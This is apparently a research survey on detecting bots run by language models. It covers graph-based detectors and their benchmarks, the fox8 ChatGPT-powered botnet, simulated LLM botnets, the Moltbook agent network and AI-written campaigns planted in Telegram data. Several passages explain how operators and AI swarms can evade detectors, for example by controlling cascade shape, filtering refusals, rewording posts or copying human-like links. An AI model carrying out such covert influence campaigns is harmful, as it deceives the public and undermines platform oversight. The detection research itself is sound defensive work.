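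Most genuine users repost without being reposted, so this pattern is a poor way to identify non-human accounts, even though the low British figure might suggest looking for it. In the data of Goel and colleagues, about 99% of all posts were either originals or direct reposts of them, so almost nobody who reposted was reposted in turn.

### What an operator controls in a cascade

An operator decides which of its accounts repost, when they repost and whom they follow. Researchers infer the cascade's tree from repost times and follower links, so the operator can influence the shape they infer for its part of the cascade. Depth and structural virality are therefore weak evidence when one operator may control most of the accounts in a cascade.

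If the same 300 accounts retweet every customer, the even pattern that Giatsoglou and colleagues found will eventually expose them. Using different accounts for each post is more expensive because it requires a larger supply, as with bought likes and stars.

The operator cannot make genuine people repost anything, but any who do repost add branches that look human because people created them. If an LLM agent wrote posts that people wanted to share, its operator would need fewer fake reposts, and most of the resulting cascade would be genuine. The cascade's shape would then give little evidence of who had started it.

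Platforms have more detailed sharing records than outside researchers do, so they could replace some of the guessed links with real ones. The tree would be more accurate, but a bot and a person who both repost directly from the author would still occupy the same position in it.

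## Graph-based detectors tested on bots run by language models

Follow links show whom an account deals with over the long term, whereas a cascade shows how one post spread. Many recent bot detectors analyse follow links with a graph neural network, a model that classifies each account partly by the features of the accounts it is linked to. SybilRank spread only trust, by a fixed rule, but a graph neural network spreads many features and learns from labelled accounts how much weight to give each. It can find patterns that nobody thought to look for, though some may exist only because of how researchers collected the accounts.

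### One round of averaging

Suppose bots usually post more links than people, and all we know about each of six accounts is the share of its posts that link to a website. A, B and C are people who follow one another. P, Q and R are bots that follow one another, but P's share is no higher than A's. In one round, each account's new value is half its own old value plus half the average of its neighbours' old values.

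| Account | Own value | Neighbours' average | New value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (person) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| B (person) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.175 |
| C (person) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| P (bot) | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.575 |
| Q (bot) | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.725 |
| R (bot) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.700 |

No threshold could separate A from P before the round, but now any threshold between 0.225 and 0.575 separates all the bots from all the people. A second round would bring in information from neighbours' neighbours.

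This works because the bots and the people each link to their own kind. If P's only neighbours were B and C, its new value would be 0.225, the same as A's. Averaging would make fake accounts with mostly genuine friends, like those on Renren, look more genuine.

### Separate weights for each kind of link

A plain average also ignores who chose the link. Bots can follow a singer without her doing anything, whereas an account that follows bots has chosen to. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *BotRGCN*, gave the two kinds of link separate weights:

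new value = a × own value + b × average of the accounts it follows + c × average of its followers

BotRGCN gives each account a long list of numbers, so a, b and c are matrices, and training determines their entries. Suppose instead that each account has a single number and training produced a = 0.5, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1. The table compares two accounts that each follow as many accounts as follow them.

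| Account | Own value | Accounts it follows | Its followers | Plain average | Separate weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singer with bot followers | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.295 |
| Account that follows bots | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.505 |

Plain averaging gives both accounts 0.40, while separate weights distinguish them. Separate weights would still give a high score to the many popular Twitter users who followed spammers back out of courtesy.

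BotRGCN uses information about each account as well as the structure of its connections. An older language model called RoBERTa converts the account's tweets and profile description into numbers. The account's list of numbers also includes six counts, such as followers and days since registration, and eleven yes-or-no properties, such as whether the account has a verified badge. When Feng, Wan and colleagues removed each group of features in turn, they found that the yes-or-no properties mattered most.

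The reported accuracy on TwiBot-20, a dataset of Twitter accounts, was 84.6%. The dataset's graph had 229,580 accounts and only 227,979 links, so the typical account had very few neighbours to average over.

### TwiBot-22

*TwiBot-22* (Feng, Tan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger dataset, which has since become a standard test for graph-based detectors. It has a million Twitter accounts, 88 million tweets and 14 kinds of link, including follows, likes, retweets and replies. The researchers started from @NeurIPSConf, the account of a machine-learning conference, and repeatedly added accounts that followed, or were followed by, those already collected. They deliberately chose accounts that differed in age, popularity and activity.

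They then tested 35 detectors, and the five most accurate all used the graph. BotRGCN was the most accurate at 79.7%, which dropped to 75.4% without the graph's links.

About 14% of the accounts in the dataset are bots, so flagging nobody would give an accuracy of about 86%. F1 better shows how much the links contributed. BotRGCN's F1 was 0.575 with the graph and 0.412 without it.

Nobody could check a million accounts by hand, so software assigned most of the labels:

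1. Seventeen members of the research group judged 1,000 accounts, with five people assigned to each.
2. Eight simple rules and seven classifiers, which had learned from 800 of those accounts, voted on all the others.
3. A program combined the votes, and a final classifier used the result to label every account.

The final labels matched the researchers' own judgments on 90.5% of the accounts set aside for checking. That is better than in many earlier datasets, but about one label in ten may still be wrong.

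Three of the seven classifiers in the second step were graph neural networks, and one was of the same type as BotRGCN. Part of BotRGCN's success may therefore come from reproducing the votes of a similar model. The same problem affects the comparison with and without links, since links helped to produce the labels.

### Simple rules that score well

In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) asked how complicated a detector has to be to do well on such data. They trained decision trees with at most four yes-or-no questions about an account and tested them on eleven Twitter datasets, including TwiBot-20 but not TwiBot-22.

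On the TwiBot-20 dataset, checking only whether an account was verified was enough to tell bots from humans with 82% accuracy. The best published detector was only about five percentage points better. The people who built the dataset had started from well-known accounts and automatically labelled every verified account as human.

Checking only whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake" did even better on another widely used dataset, cresci-2017, with 98% accuracy. The human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which software replied to people who had tweeted that word.

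The simple rules were 71% accurate on the RTbust accounts, compared with 93% for the best detector. Hays and colleagues did not have the times between retweets, which had helped the people who labelled the accounts recognise bots. This suggests that timing contains information that a profile does not. It also means that a detector based on timing was partly learning the labellers' criterion.

A detector that has learned what bots are like in general should also work on data from other researchers. Hays and colleagues trained a larger classifier on all but one of the datasets and tested it on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots it caught and the share of people it did not flag. Guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored between 52% and 62% on seven of ten datasets, and between 77% and 84% on the other three, which shared accounts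 or collection methods with the training data.

This classifier used only four counts, such as followers and tweets, so its failure does not prove that a graph neural network would fail too. Feng, Tan and colleagues trained detectors on one community within TwiBot-22 and tested them on another, and BotRGCN transferred best of those they compared. But all those communities came from the same collection, and the same software labeled their accounts. A harder test would use bots that did not exist when the dataset was built.

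### The fox8 botnet

A real botnet of that kind appeared on Twitter in early 2023. ChatGPT refuses some requests with a standard message that calls it an AI language model, and careless operators let their bots post these refusals. For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts.

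Most of these accounts were probably not bots. Yang and Menczer checked 100 of them and judged that 76 belonged to people who were quoting ChatGPT. Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, which looked like news outlets but published copied articles and urged visitors to install suspicious software. Of all the accounts, 1,140 had linked to at least one of these websites. Yang and Menczer named the botnet fox8 after one of the sites. Researchers later detected this botnet almost perfectly by comparing posting times across accounts.

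Each fox8 account followed 13.4 others in the botnet on average, and 13.7 others followed it. Follower counts varied little, with a standard deviation of 5.2. If a program had assigned the same number of links at random, the standard deviation would have been about 3.7. Among people, the spread is much wider because a few accounts have very many followers and most have few. Yang and Menczer concluded that someone had engineered the links.

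The accounts also replied to one another. About 0.2% of all possible pairs had a reply between them, compared with 0.016% among the other accounts that had used the phrase. The result is more convincing because those other accounts had also shown an interest in AI and so had some reason to talk to each other.

However, about 60 of the average fox8 account's 74 followers were outside the botnet. Nobody established how many of those were people. If many were, a method such as SybilRank would have found no clear bottleneck around the botnet.

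Botometer recognised almost none of the fox8 accounts as bots. Most were more than seven years old, and they mixed original tweets, replies and retweets in fairly natural proportions. A text classifier from OpenAI did better, with an F1 of 0.84 on the fox8 accounts and an equal number of human accounts. But when Yang and Menczer ran it on 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it flagged 815. They inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious.

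The links were therefore good evidence that the accounts belonged together, but researchers found the botnet by searching for ChatGPT's refusals, not through the links. An operator who filtered out those refusals would have escaped this search, so fox8 may be unusually crude.

### Simulated botnets and a detector trained on Twitter

Real LLM botnets are hard to find, so researchers have built simulated ones. In *BotSim*, Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025) had LLM agents post and comment in a simulated network, then combined the agents' activity with data from real Reddit users to make a dataset called BotSim-24. They found that detectors which worked well on older datasets did worse on BotSim-24.

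Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, trained several kinds of detector on TwiBot-22, whose accounts date from before ChatGPT, and tested them on bots from three LLM simulations: BotSim-24, EvoBot and OASIS. The table gives the detectors' accuracy.

| Detector | Main evidence | TwiBot-22 | OASIS | BotSim-24 | EvoBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text detector from 2019 | Tweets | 69.7% | 68.3% | 50.8% | 58.8% |
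| Random forest | Profile data | 73.6% | 73.4% | 75.7% | 69.3% |
| GCN | Features and links, all of one kind | 81.6% | 80.5% | 72.7% | 78.1% |
| BotRGCN | Features and several kinds of link | 81.6% | 82.7% | 89.9% | 88.5% |
| S-HGN | Features and several kinds of link | 76.7% | 85.6% | 87.7% | 82.6% |

On BotSim-24, the text detector did no better than chance, while BotRGCN was about 90% accurate. BotRGCN was also more accurate on all three simulations than on the Twitter data it had trained on. A detector trained without any LLM bots could apparently identify them by their links.

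The gap between text and structure is probably smaller than it looks in these figures. The text detector was old and had not been trained on text from modern language models. Classifiers trained on such text have done much better, as in Pagan and colleagues' work on X, Bluesky and Reddit. BotRGCN also uses text and profile data, so its advantage did not come only from links. On BotSim-24, detectors that used only profile data reached 71% to 78%. The links may account for most of the remaining 12 or so points, but the table does not separate their effect from that of the other features.

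### Why the simulated bots stood out

Bu and colleagues give two reasons, the first of which is that the bots were isolated from one another. In the three simulations, fewer than 2% of pairs of bots were connected by any chain of follow links, whereas about 92% of pairs of people on Facebook are within five steps of each other. Most of EvoBot's bots had one follower among the other bots, and none had more than four.

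An isolated account has no neighbours to average over, so both link terms in BotRGCN's formula are zero. The detector can recognise this pattern if isolated accounts in its training data were often bots. Bu and colleagues found that the bots in TwiBot-22 also had few links among themselves, which may explain why a detector trained on that dataset worked on the simulations.

The second reason is that the simulated bots tended to repeat the same action, such as commenting, with every account they were linked to. A person with four friends on a network may answer one every day, like another's photos and ignore the other two for months. GCN cannot detect this difference because it treats every link as the same kind, whereas BotRGCN and S-HGN can because they process likes, comments and follows separately.

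Both patterns seem to come from how the simulations worked. The agents decided what to write and whom to answer from moment to moment, and nobody had given them a reason to build up a circle of contacts. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found tight clusters of accounts in a social network populated only by LLM agents, so such agents evidently do not always end up isolated. The distribution of links per account also differed from that of human networks, which the study suggests could help detection.

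The fox8 botnet was also densely linked, so a detector that had learned to associate bots with isolation could miss it, although its very even follower counts might reveal it. Bu and colleagues left fox8 out of their comparison, so their results do not show how well BotRGCN would have detected the best-documented real case.

### How far the results carry over

BotRGCN's accuracy fell to about 70% when the simulated bots' links resembled those among people. Published attacks, such as Yang, Zeng and colleagues' *RoBCTRL* (2025), have also substantially reduced the accuracy of graph-based detectors.

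The 70% figure comes from a small, artificial test with 1,000 people from TwiBot-20 and 1,000 bots. The bots were linked mainly to other bots, so they never had to persuade a real user to follow them. The test therefore doesn't show how often LLM agents would succeed in doing so.

Bu and colleagues point out that a botnet with realistic internal links often remains cut off from the rest of the network, and they suggest that future detectors look for this separation. Trust-spreading methods rely on the same bottleneck. It would help detect bots linked only to one another, but not fake accounts with many real users as friends, like those on Renren.

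Some of the published scores also look like mistakes. Three of the four detectors that used profile data had the same accuracy and F1 on the bots with human-like links as on EvoBot, and the fourth had the same F1. The two sets contain different accounts, so scores that match to one decimal place are very unlikely. The graph-based detectors' scores do differ between the sets, but these matches are a reason to wait for someone to repeat the test.

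The OASIS simulation contained no people, so the researchers added 1,000 human accounts from elsewhere. A detector can then do well by identifying which source an account came from, as the "earthquake" rule did. That would not work in real use, where bots and people would be on the same platform at the same time.

Even the best result would leave a platform with many false alarms. If BotRGCN correctly classified 89.9% of bots and 89.9% of people, and 1% of accounts were bots, only about 8% of the accounts it flagged would be bots.

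### Combining behaviour and text

Links and text can each make up for gaps in the other. *LGB* (2024) combines a language model with a graph neural network. In tests on TwiBot-20, this detector could still rely on links when researchers randomly removed parts of the accounts' text, and the text helped more when they removed links instead.

A newer language model can also be used as the detector. *MAG-Bot* (Zhao and Qi, 2026) gave a language model the profile data, activity statistics and recent tweets of each of 585 accounts from TwiBot-22, and it classified 58% of the accounts correctly. A team of models that each examined one kind of evidence classified 70% correctly, and recall was 83%, compared with 60% for the single model.

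This result is weaker than it appears. The published precision, recall and accuracy figures are consistent only if roughly 72% of the test accounts were bots, in which case a program that flagged every account would have been slightly more accurate than the team. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in TwiBot-22's labels, but the result is not evidence that a language model can replace a detector trained for the task.

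Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, combined behaviour and text in a detector designed for LLM bots. It uses three kinds of evidence:

- **Profile:** the account's description, age, follower counts and settings.
- **Actions:** a string that records whether each post was an original tweet, a retweet or a reply, along with how far the string can be compressed. A repetitive routine compresses more than a varied one.
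- **AI-text scores:** the results of two programs that estimate how likely a language model is to have written each tweet, summarised for the whole account.

TRACE-Bot processes text and numbers separately, and a final classifier combines the two. Unlike BotRGCN, it does not average over an account's neighbours, so the links within a botnet would not directly affect how it classifies an account.

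TRACE-Bot's accuracy was 98.46% on the fox8 data and 97.50% on BotSim-24. These are the highest scores in this area, but TRACE-Bot was trained and tested on accounts from the same datasets. BotRGCN scored 89.9% on BotSim-24 after training only on Twitter accounts, so its result is not comparable to TRACE-Bot's. The TRACE-Bot paper describes fox8 as having more than 9,000 accounts, the number Yang and Menczer's search returned, but the dataset they published has 1,140 bots and 1,140 people.

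The fox8 accounts are also easier to classify than accounts on a real platform would be. The bots mostly promoted cryptocurrency in 2023, while the people came from four older collections, with tweets from years before ChatGPT. A classifier could therefore separate the groups by topic or date without learning anything about automation. On a platform where 1% of accounts are bots, an error rate of 1.54% for both bots and people would mean that about 39% of flagged accounts were bots. That would be good enough to choose accounts for human review, if the error rate stayed the same on new data.

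TRACE-Bot would probably perform worse on people who use ChatGPT to write their own posts. None of the people in the fox8 data could have done this, because their tweets predate ChatGPT. On a current platform, the AI-text scores would make anyone who asks a model to polish or translate a post look more like a bot, and TRACE-Bot would have to rely on the profile and the sequence of actions to classify them as human.

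## Moltbook, a social network populated by AI agents

Most of the LLM bots in the previous section acted in simulations. Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, gave researchers a record of large numbers of LLM agents acting on a live site. As on Reddit, agents post in topic-based communities, comment on posts, reply to comments and vote, but people are only supposed to watch. This reverses the usual detection problem, because software is meant to run every account and researchers have tried to find the people behind some of them.

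### Scheduled wake-ups

Many of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to files and tools on its owner's computer. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) explains that the model is interchangeable. A file called HEARTBEAT.md wakes the agent on a schedule. To have the agent join Moltbook, its owner installs the site's instructions. The agent then fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server each time it wakes and works through it. It may read the feed, comment, write a post or do nothing.

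At first, the wake-ups were at least four hours apart. *Form Without Function* reports that Moltbook changed the interval to 30 minutes on 5 February, which matters for any study of timing that covers that date.

### Evidence that people posted through agents

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts how the security firm Wiz discovered that Moltbook had left its database open to anyone. The database listed about 17,000 human owners for 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 agents each. The news site 404 Media found that outsiders could have used the database to post as any agent. Owners could also tell their own agents what to write. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several widely shared screenshots of Moltbook were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist.

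It is unclear how many operators there were. *Form Without Function* counted 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, and all but eight were linked to only one. Its conclusion that Moltbook had no bot farms is too strong, because 71% of these X accounts had a default picture and no description, and one person can open many such accounts. Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, found 2,328 agents linked to one X account, which belongs to Moltbook's creator.

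Data from Moltbook therefore describe a mixture of agents acting alone, agents following their owners' orders, simple scripts and probably some people.

### Shallow threads and short paths

In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) analysed the site's first 3.5 days, a period with 6,159 active agents, 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. In this network, a reply creates a link from its author to the author of the post or comment it answers.

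| Measurement | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Reciprocity | 0.197 |
| Mean depth of a comment | 1.07 |
| Comments that received no reply | 93.5% |
| Median wait for a post's first comment | 24 seconds |
| Agents in the largest connected group | Over 97% |
| Average path between two agents in that group | 2.91 steps |
| Average clustering | 0.470 |

A comment on a post has a depth of 1, a reply to that comment has a depth of 2, and so on. The mean depth was 1.07, so agents commented on posts but hardly ever replied to each other's comments.

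The last three rows resemble a human network and differ from the simulated botnets, whose bots were mostly cut off from one another. But a few very active agents are enough to produce short paths. Half the agents replied to at most one other agent, while the mean was 11.7, so a few must have replied to a great many. Any two agents that received replies from the same active agent are connected in two steps through that agent.

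Busy repliers can also produce high clustering. If an agent's only contacts are two busy repliers, and one has ever replied to the other, the agent's clustering is 1, the maximum, even though it belongs to no circle of friends. Average clustering gives this agent as much weight as one with a thousand contacts. Across all cases in which one agent is linked to two others, the fraction in which those two are also linked is only 0.043. High clustering was a sign of real acquaintance in Boykin and Roychowdhury's e-mail data, but it is weak evidence of acquaintance on Moltbook.

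Some of the shallowness may come from how researchers collected the data. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) used a Moltbook data feed that returned only direct comments on posts. *Form Without Function* reports that 85.6% of threads had no replies to comments, but its main crawl captured only some of the deeper replies. To reduce this problem, the study collected 7,243 of the busiest posts again at full depth. The deepest thread it found had 47 levels, so agents can have long exchanges.

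### Comparison with randomised networks

Some of these patterns could arise only because a few agents are far more active than the rest. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, tested this on data collected on 2 February, covering 17,417 agents and 161,320 links. They repeatedly swapped the ends of links at random, so that every agent kept the same number of incoming and outgoing links but had different partners.

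The share of agents in the largest connected group was about the same in the real and randomised networks, so differences in activity are enough to explain why nearly all the agents were connected. The real network had higher clustering and higher modularity, which measures how strongly a network divides into communities. Mutual links were rarer than expected by chance.

Hou and Ji also report that nearly every pattern of connections among three agents, including closed triangles, was less common than in the randomised networks. This is hard to reconcile with the higher clustering, which should mean more triangles because swapping the ends of links barely changes how many pairs of contacts the agents have. The conflict may arise because they measured clustering on the whole network but counted three-agent patterns in a random sample of 5,000 agents. Their finding of few mutual links is easier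 to accept because other studies also found few, though those studies disagree widely about how few.

### Why the reciprocity figures disagree

Holtz measured a reciprocity of 19.7%, while Li measured 1.09%. Both used the same formula, which counts each mutual pair as two returned links. Holtz found 6,899 mutual pairs among 70,145 links, and Li found 371 among 68,207.

| Study | Period | What counts as a link | Comments in the data | Reciprocity |
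| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holtz | First 3.5 days | Reply to a post or comment | 115,031 | 19.7% |
| Price and colleagues | 12 days | Comment on a post | 192,410 | 1.0% |
| Li | 14 days | Comment on a post | 447,043 | 1.09% |
| *Form Without Function* | 40 days | Interaction between two agents | 6.7 million | 3.3% |

Reciprocity depends on how a link is defined. Suppose agent A writes a post, agent B comments on it, and A answers B's comment. The two have a mutual link by Holtz's definition but not by Li's, because A has not commented on a post by B. A conversation under a single post therefore never counts as reciprocal in Li's data.

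But the definition probably can't explain the whole gap. At 0.07 replies per comment, Holtz's data had about 8,000 replies to comments, and each could complete at most one mutual pair. If comments on posts alone had given a reciprocity of 1%, they would have supplied about 350 pairs. To supply the other 6,500, about four in five of the replies would have had to complete a new pair. That could happen if post authors replied to their commenters one by one, but in the 40-day data only 8.6% of authors ever commented in their own threads.

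Missing data also lower measured reciprocity, because a mutual pair disappears if either of its links is lost. In Li's data, 39% of comments have no author's name. If every link rests on one comment and the names are missing at random, 61% of links survive but only 0.61², or 37%, of mutual pairs. Measured reciprocity is then 61% of the true value, and correcting for this would raise Li's figure to about 1.8%.

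Li also collected only 11.6% of the comments posted during the 14 days, so most of the mutual links could be missing from the data. If the collected comments were a random sample, the same reasoning would raise the estimate to about 15%. But Li collected whole threads, and most of the comments date from the earlier days, so 15% illustrates the possible effect of the missing data and isn't a usable estimate.

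The 1.0% that Price and colleagues found may not be independent confirmation, although their study had few missing names. It contains 20,040 posts, while the public dataset that Lewis used has 290,251 for the site's first twelve days. If Price and colleagues had about 7% of the posts, they too would have missed most mutual links.

The effect of the time window is harder to judge. The site was smaller in its first days, so two active agents were more likely to meet again. But Price and colleagues also computed a separate network for each day, and the median reciprocity from 30 January to 3 February was only 0.57%. Early data therefore doesn't guarantee high reciprocity, though a single day gives agents little time to return a comment.

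The 3.3% from *Form Without Function* is probably the best estimate for the whole site because it is based on by far the most data. That dataset is public, and counting both kinds of link in it would show how much of the gap comes from the definition.

The highest reciprocity figure, Holtz's 19.7%, is not clearly non-human. Holtz compares it with rates of 30–70% on human social networks, and the lower end of the human range in *Form Without Function* is the share of Twitter follows that are returned. Replies make a fairer comparison than follows. Corrected for density, Holtz's figure gives a ρ of 0.195, close to the 0.19 that Garlaschelli and Loffredo measured for e-mail at a university. A reciprocity of 1% to 3% would be more unusual, but a detector would need the same measurement from a human forum with the same kind of threads for comparison.

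### Using regular timing to identify autonomous agents

Li tried to separate autonomous agents from those that people were prompting. An agent that acts only at scheduled wake-ups should post at regular intervals, whereas one prompted by a person might post at any time. Li therefore computed the coefficient of variation (CV) of the gaps between each agent's posts, and classified agents with a CV below 0.5 as autonomous and those with a CV above 1.0 as human-influenced.

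The method needs at least five posts from an agent, and only 9,838 of 55,932 agents had that many. It classified 15.3% of these as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, and left 29.9% undecided. Li also traced six themes that had made headlines, including claims of consciousness and a mock religion called Crustafarianism. None began with a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concluded that people were behind most of the site's famous content.

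The method therefore treats a high CV as evidence of a person, although software can also produce a high CV. The table shows the CVs of four hypothetical agents that no human ever prompts.

| How the agent posts | CV | Li's category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| At half of its four-hourly wake-ups, chosen at random | 0.71 | Undecided |
| Every four hours for two days, then every half hour for two days | 1.24 | Human-influenced |
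| Every four hours for five days, plus one 44-hour gap | 1.34 | Human-influenced |

The last two cases are realistic, because Moltbook changed its wake-up interval in the middle of Li's study and Li reports that the site was offline for 44 hours. The only gaps Li describes removing are those shorter than a second. An agent that followed its instructions perfectly could therefore end up in the human-influenced category.

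*Form Without Function* examined the 100 most active agents still posting at the end of its dataset and found 99 of them irregular. Most had a median gap of less than four minutes between actions. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for any person.

The two studies are not directly comparable. *Form Without Function* set its cutoff at 0.7 and appears to have counted comments as well as posts, while Li left comments out because agents can react to them at any time. Some of the 99 might have looked regular if only their posts had been counted. Still, the result contradicts the idea that irregular timing in general means a human is involved.

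### The shutdown as a test of the method

Li had no confirmed examples of autonomous or human-prompted agents. Neither the content of posts nor features of the owners' X accounts were significantly related to the timing categories, so Li relied mainly on the shutdown to validate the categories. After the security breach, Moltbook reset every agent's access key, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

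Li gives two conflicting accounts of what happened next. In one, human-influenced agents came back first, and 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours had irregular timing. In the other, scheduled agents needed no manual reconfiguration, so they resumed before people returned. Li bases the second account on the finding that 47.9% of active agents were autonomous between 3 and 6 February, compared with 9.2% before the shutdown. That account contradicts the statement that every key had been reset. A three-day window also tends to make agents look more regular, as Li found when extending the study from ten days to fourteen.

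The dates are also inconsistent. Li puts the shutdown at 17:35 on 31 January and the restart at 13:25 on 3 February, which is about 68 hours, not 44. Li's data also include comments from 2 February, and Price and colleagues counted 7,899 posts that day and no comments on 1 February. A restart at 13:25 on 2 February would fit all of this and make the shutdown almost exactly 44 hours long.

If so, Li's "first six hours" began a day after the site reopened and can't show who returned first, so the shutdown doesn't support the method. People may still have started most of the viral themes, since there is other evidence that they posted through agents, but the timing analysis adds little to that evidence. Lewis, by contrast, argues that traces in the timestamps rule out human control of three particular agents.

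### Four accounts that commented together

Timing worked better when Li compared accounts with one another. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February (131,399 of 405,707). Nearly all of their comments with a usable timestamp were from 5 February. Li found 877 posts where at least two of the four had commented. The median gap between their comments on these posts was 12 seconds, and about three quarters of the gaps were under a minute.

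Agents on Moltbook often comment within seconds, so a short gap between comments on one post would be weak evidence of coordination. Hundreds of short gaps among the same four accounts are much harder to explain without a shared script. The four accounts' comments were also more varied than a typical account's, so a search for copied text would probably have missed them.

The gaps are good evidence that the accounts acted together, but they do not show whether one person owned them. The 32% may also be far too high as a share of all activity. Li puts the total by 10 February at 3.86 million comments, and the 131,399 known comments are only 3.4% of that.

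### Coordination episodes in MoltGraph

Mukherjee and colleagues searched for coordination in 30 days of data covering 11,874 agents and 57,465 posts. They counted an episode whenever at least five agents commented or voted on the same post within ten minutes. They found 5,479 episodes, which involved nearly nine agents on average and lasted about four minutes.

Agents that read the same feed on a schedule could produce such episodes without coordinating. Suppose 1,000 agents each wake once every half hour, at random times. About 333 of them wake in any ten minutes, and if 2% of those comment on the post at the top of the feed, it receives about seven comments, which is enough for an episode. Mukherjee and colleagues did not compare their count with a null model of this kind, and they warn that coordination on the site need not be malicious.

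They also report that coordinated posts received 506% more comments and votes in their first five days than similar posts without an episode. Part of this difference follows from the definition, because a post needs at least five interactions to have an episode, and most posts on Moltbook receive no comments. Later appearances in the site's feeds are a better test. Coordinated posts appeared there 243% more often, or 105% more often once the researchers excluded accounts linked to the site itself. However, interesting posts would attract both quick reactions and a place in the feed, so this doesn't prove that coordination made the posts visible.

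Two agents in the same data were an exception to the one-sided pattern. One replied to the other 137 times and received 123 replies, across more than 100 posts. A detector that flagged only accounts that never return contact would have missed them.

### What comes from the models and what from their instructions

If low reciprocity and shallow threads came from language models themselves, a detector could look for them on any platform. *Form Without Function* tested whether they do by using 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to compare agents' behaviour before and after each change.

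| Change | Date | Measurement | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wake-ups every 30 minutes | 5 February | Posts that received a comment | 90.1% | 32.0% |
| Limits on new agents | 8 February | Actions on an agent's first day | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main community | 14 February | Posts about cryptocurrency there per day | 24,055 | 4,167 |
| Checklist that discouraged needless posts | About 1 March | Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |

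Moltbook applied each change to everyone at once, so there was no comparison group, and the site was changing quickly for other reasons. But most of the shifts were large and closely followed the new instructions. Agents also tended to ignore general advice, such as voting for good posts, until the site made it a step in the checklist.

The instructions may also explain the low reciprocity. Until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for agents to look for comments on their own posts. An agent that only reads the feed and responds to new posts will rarely return to a conversation, whatever model it uses.

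*Form Without Function* gives inconsistent explanations for why agents are usually absent from the threads they start. It first attributes this to the model, because no change in instructions had affected it, but later to a step missing from the instructions. The March checklist made answering comments on an agent's own posts the top priority, yet the share of threads in which the original poster took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. That seems to favour the first explanation, but the comparison split the data on 5 March, so the "before" period may include several days under the new checklist.

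The other behaviours it attributes to the models are mostly features of their text, such as an agreeable tone and similar self-descriptions. Kang and colleagues' experiment with web agents also suggested that timing reflects the surrounding software more than the model. A few lines of instructions could therefore change much of what looks like a structural signature of LLM agents on Moltbook. For example, an operator on another platform could raise reciprocity by telling its agents to answer everyone who writes to them.

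No study here compared agents running on different models under the same instructions, which would be the most direct way to separate the influence of the model from that of the instructions.

### Whether the patterns lasted

*Form Without Function* covers 40 days of data, ending on 9 March, and its totals show that low reciprocity and flat threads persisted beyond the first few days. The time to the first comment also changed little, with a median of 55 seconds compared with Holtz's 24.

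Other early patterns did not last. In Holtz's data, 94.6% of posts received at least one comment, but over the 40 days only 40.4% did. Of the agents that had acted at least five times, 92.7% had been inactive for more than two days when the data ended. A detector trained on Moltbook's first week would have learned from agents that were mostly inactive by March and from instructions that the site had since rewritten.

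## AI-written campaigns planted in Telegram data

The Moltbook researchers had no list of which agents were actually acting together, so they could not say how many coordinated groups they had missed. The same gap makes it hard to judge a proposal published in *Science* in January (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026). *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* warns of swarms of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to the responses they get, and need little human oversight.

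Such agents could evade detectors that look for copied text or simultaneous posts, but Schroeder and colleagues still want platforms to scan their traffic continuously for anomalous coordination. Marcus, one of the 22 authors, uses the phrase "statistically unlikely coordination" in *AI bot swarms threaten to undermine democracy*. The idea is that agents can reword every post but still have to act together, and that a platform looking for coordination doesn't have to decide which claims are true. Because Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to adapt, for example by imitating real grassroots movements, they hope to make campaigns more expensive and easier to discover rather than stop them all.

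The article doesn't test this proposal, but it recommends using simulated swarms to test detectors. In October, *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested several detectors on both real and simulated data.

### Fictional campaigns with known members

Telegram channels broadcast to subscribers and can forward one another's posts, labeled with their source. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected all 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels posted from March to August 2025. About a fifth concerned the war in Gaza or the conflict between Israel and Iran. They found most of the channels by following forwards from six starting channels, then searched for channels with perspectives that were still missing.

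The researchers used the language model Qwen2.5-72B to write campaigns and added these to the data, without posting anything on Telegram. A typical campaign had ten invented channels, each written in the style of a real one. Each channel published ten ordinary posts a day about the news as cover, and four that promoted a fictional claim, for example that an invented relief group was diverting aid convoys.

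Across the 20 campaign designs, the channels posted identical text, paraphrases, a mixture of English and Russian, or the same claim in each channel's own voice. They posted within five minutes of each other or over six hours, with or without a shared link. Some campaigns had five or 20 channels, some ran during the first two weeks of the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, and some promoted vague rumours with no distinctive names. In two quiet campaigns, each channel published only one campaign post a day. The researchers generated each design three times, with new text and different borrowed styles.

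### Five detectors

| Detector | What counts as a match between two channels |
| --- | --- |
| Identical text | The same text within an hour |
| Shared links | The same link within an hour |
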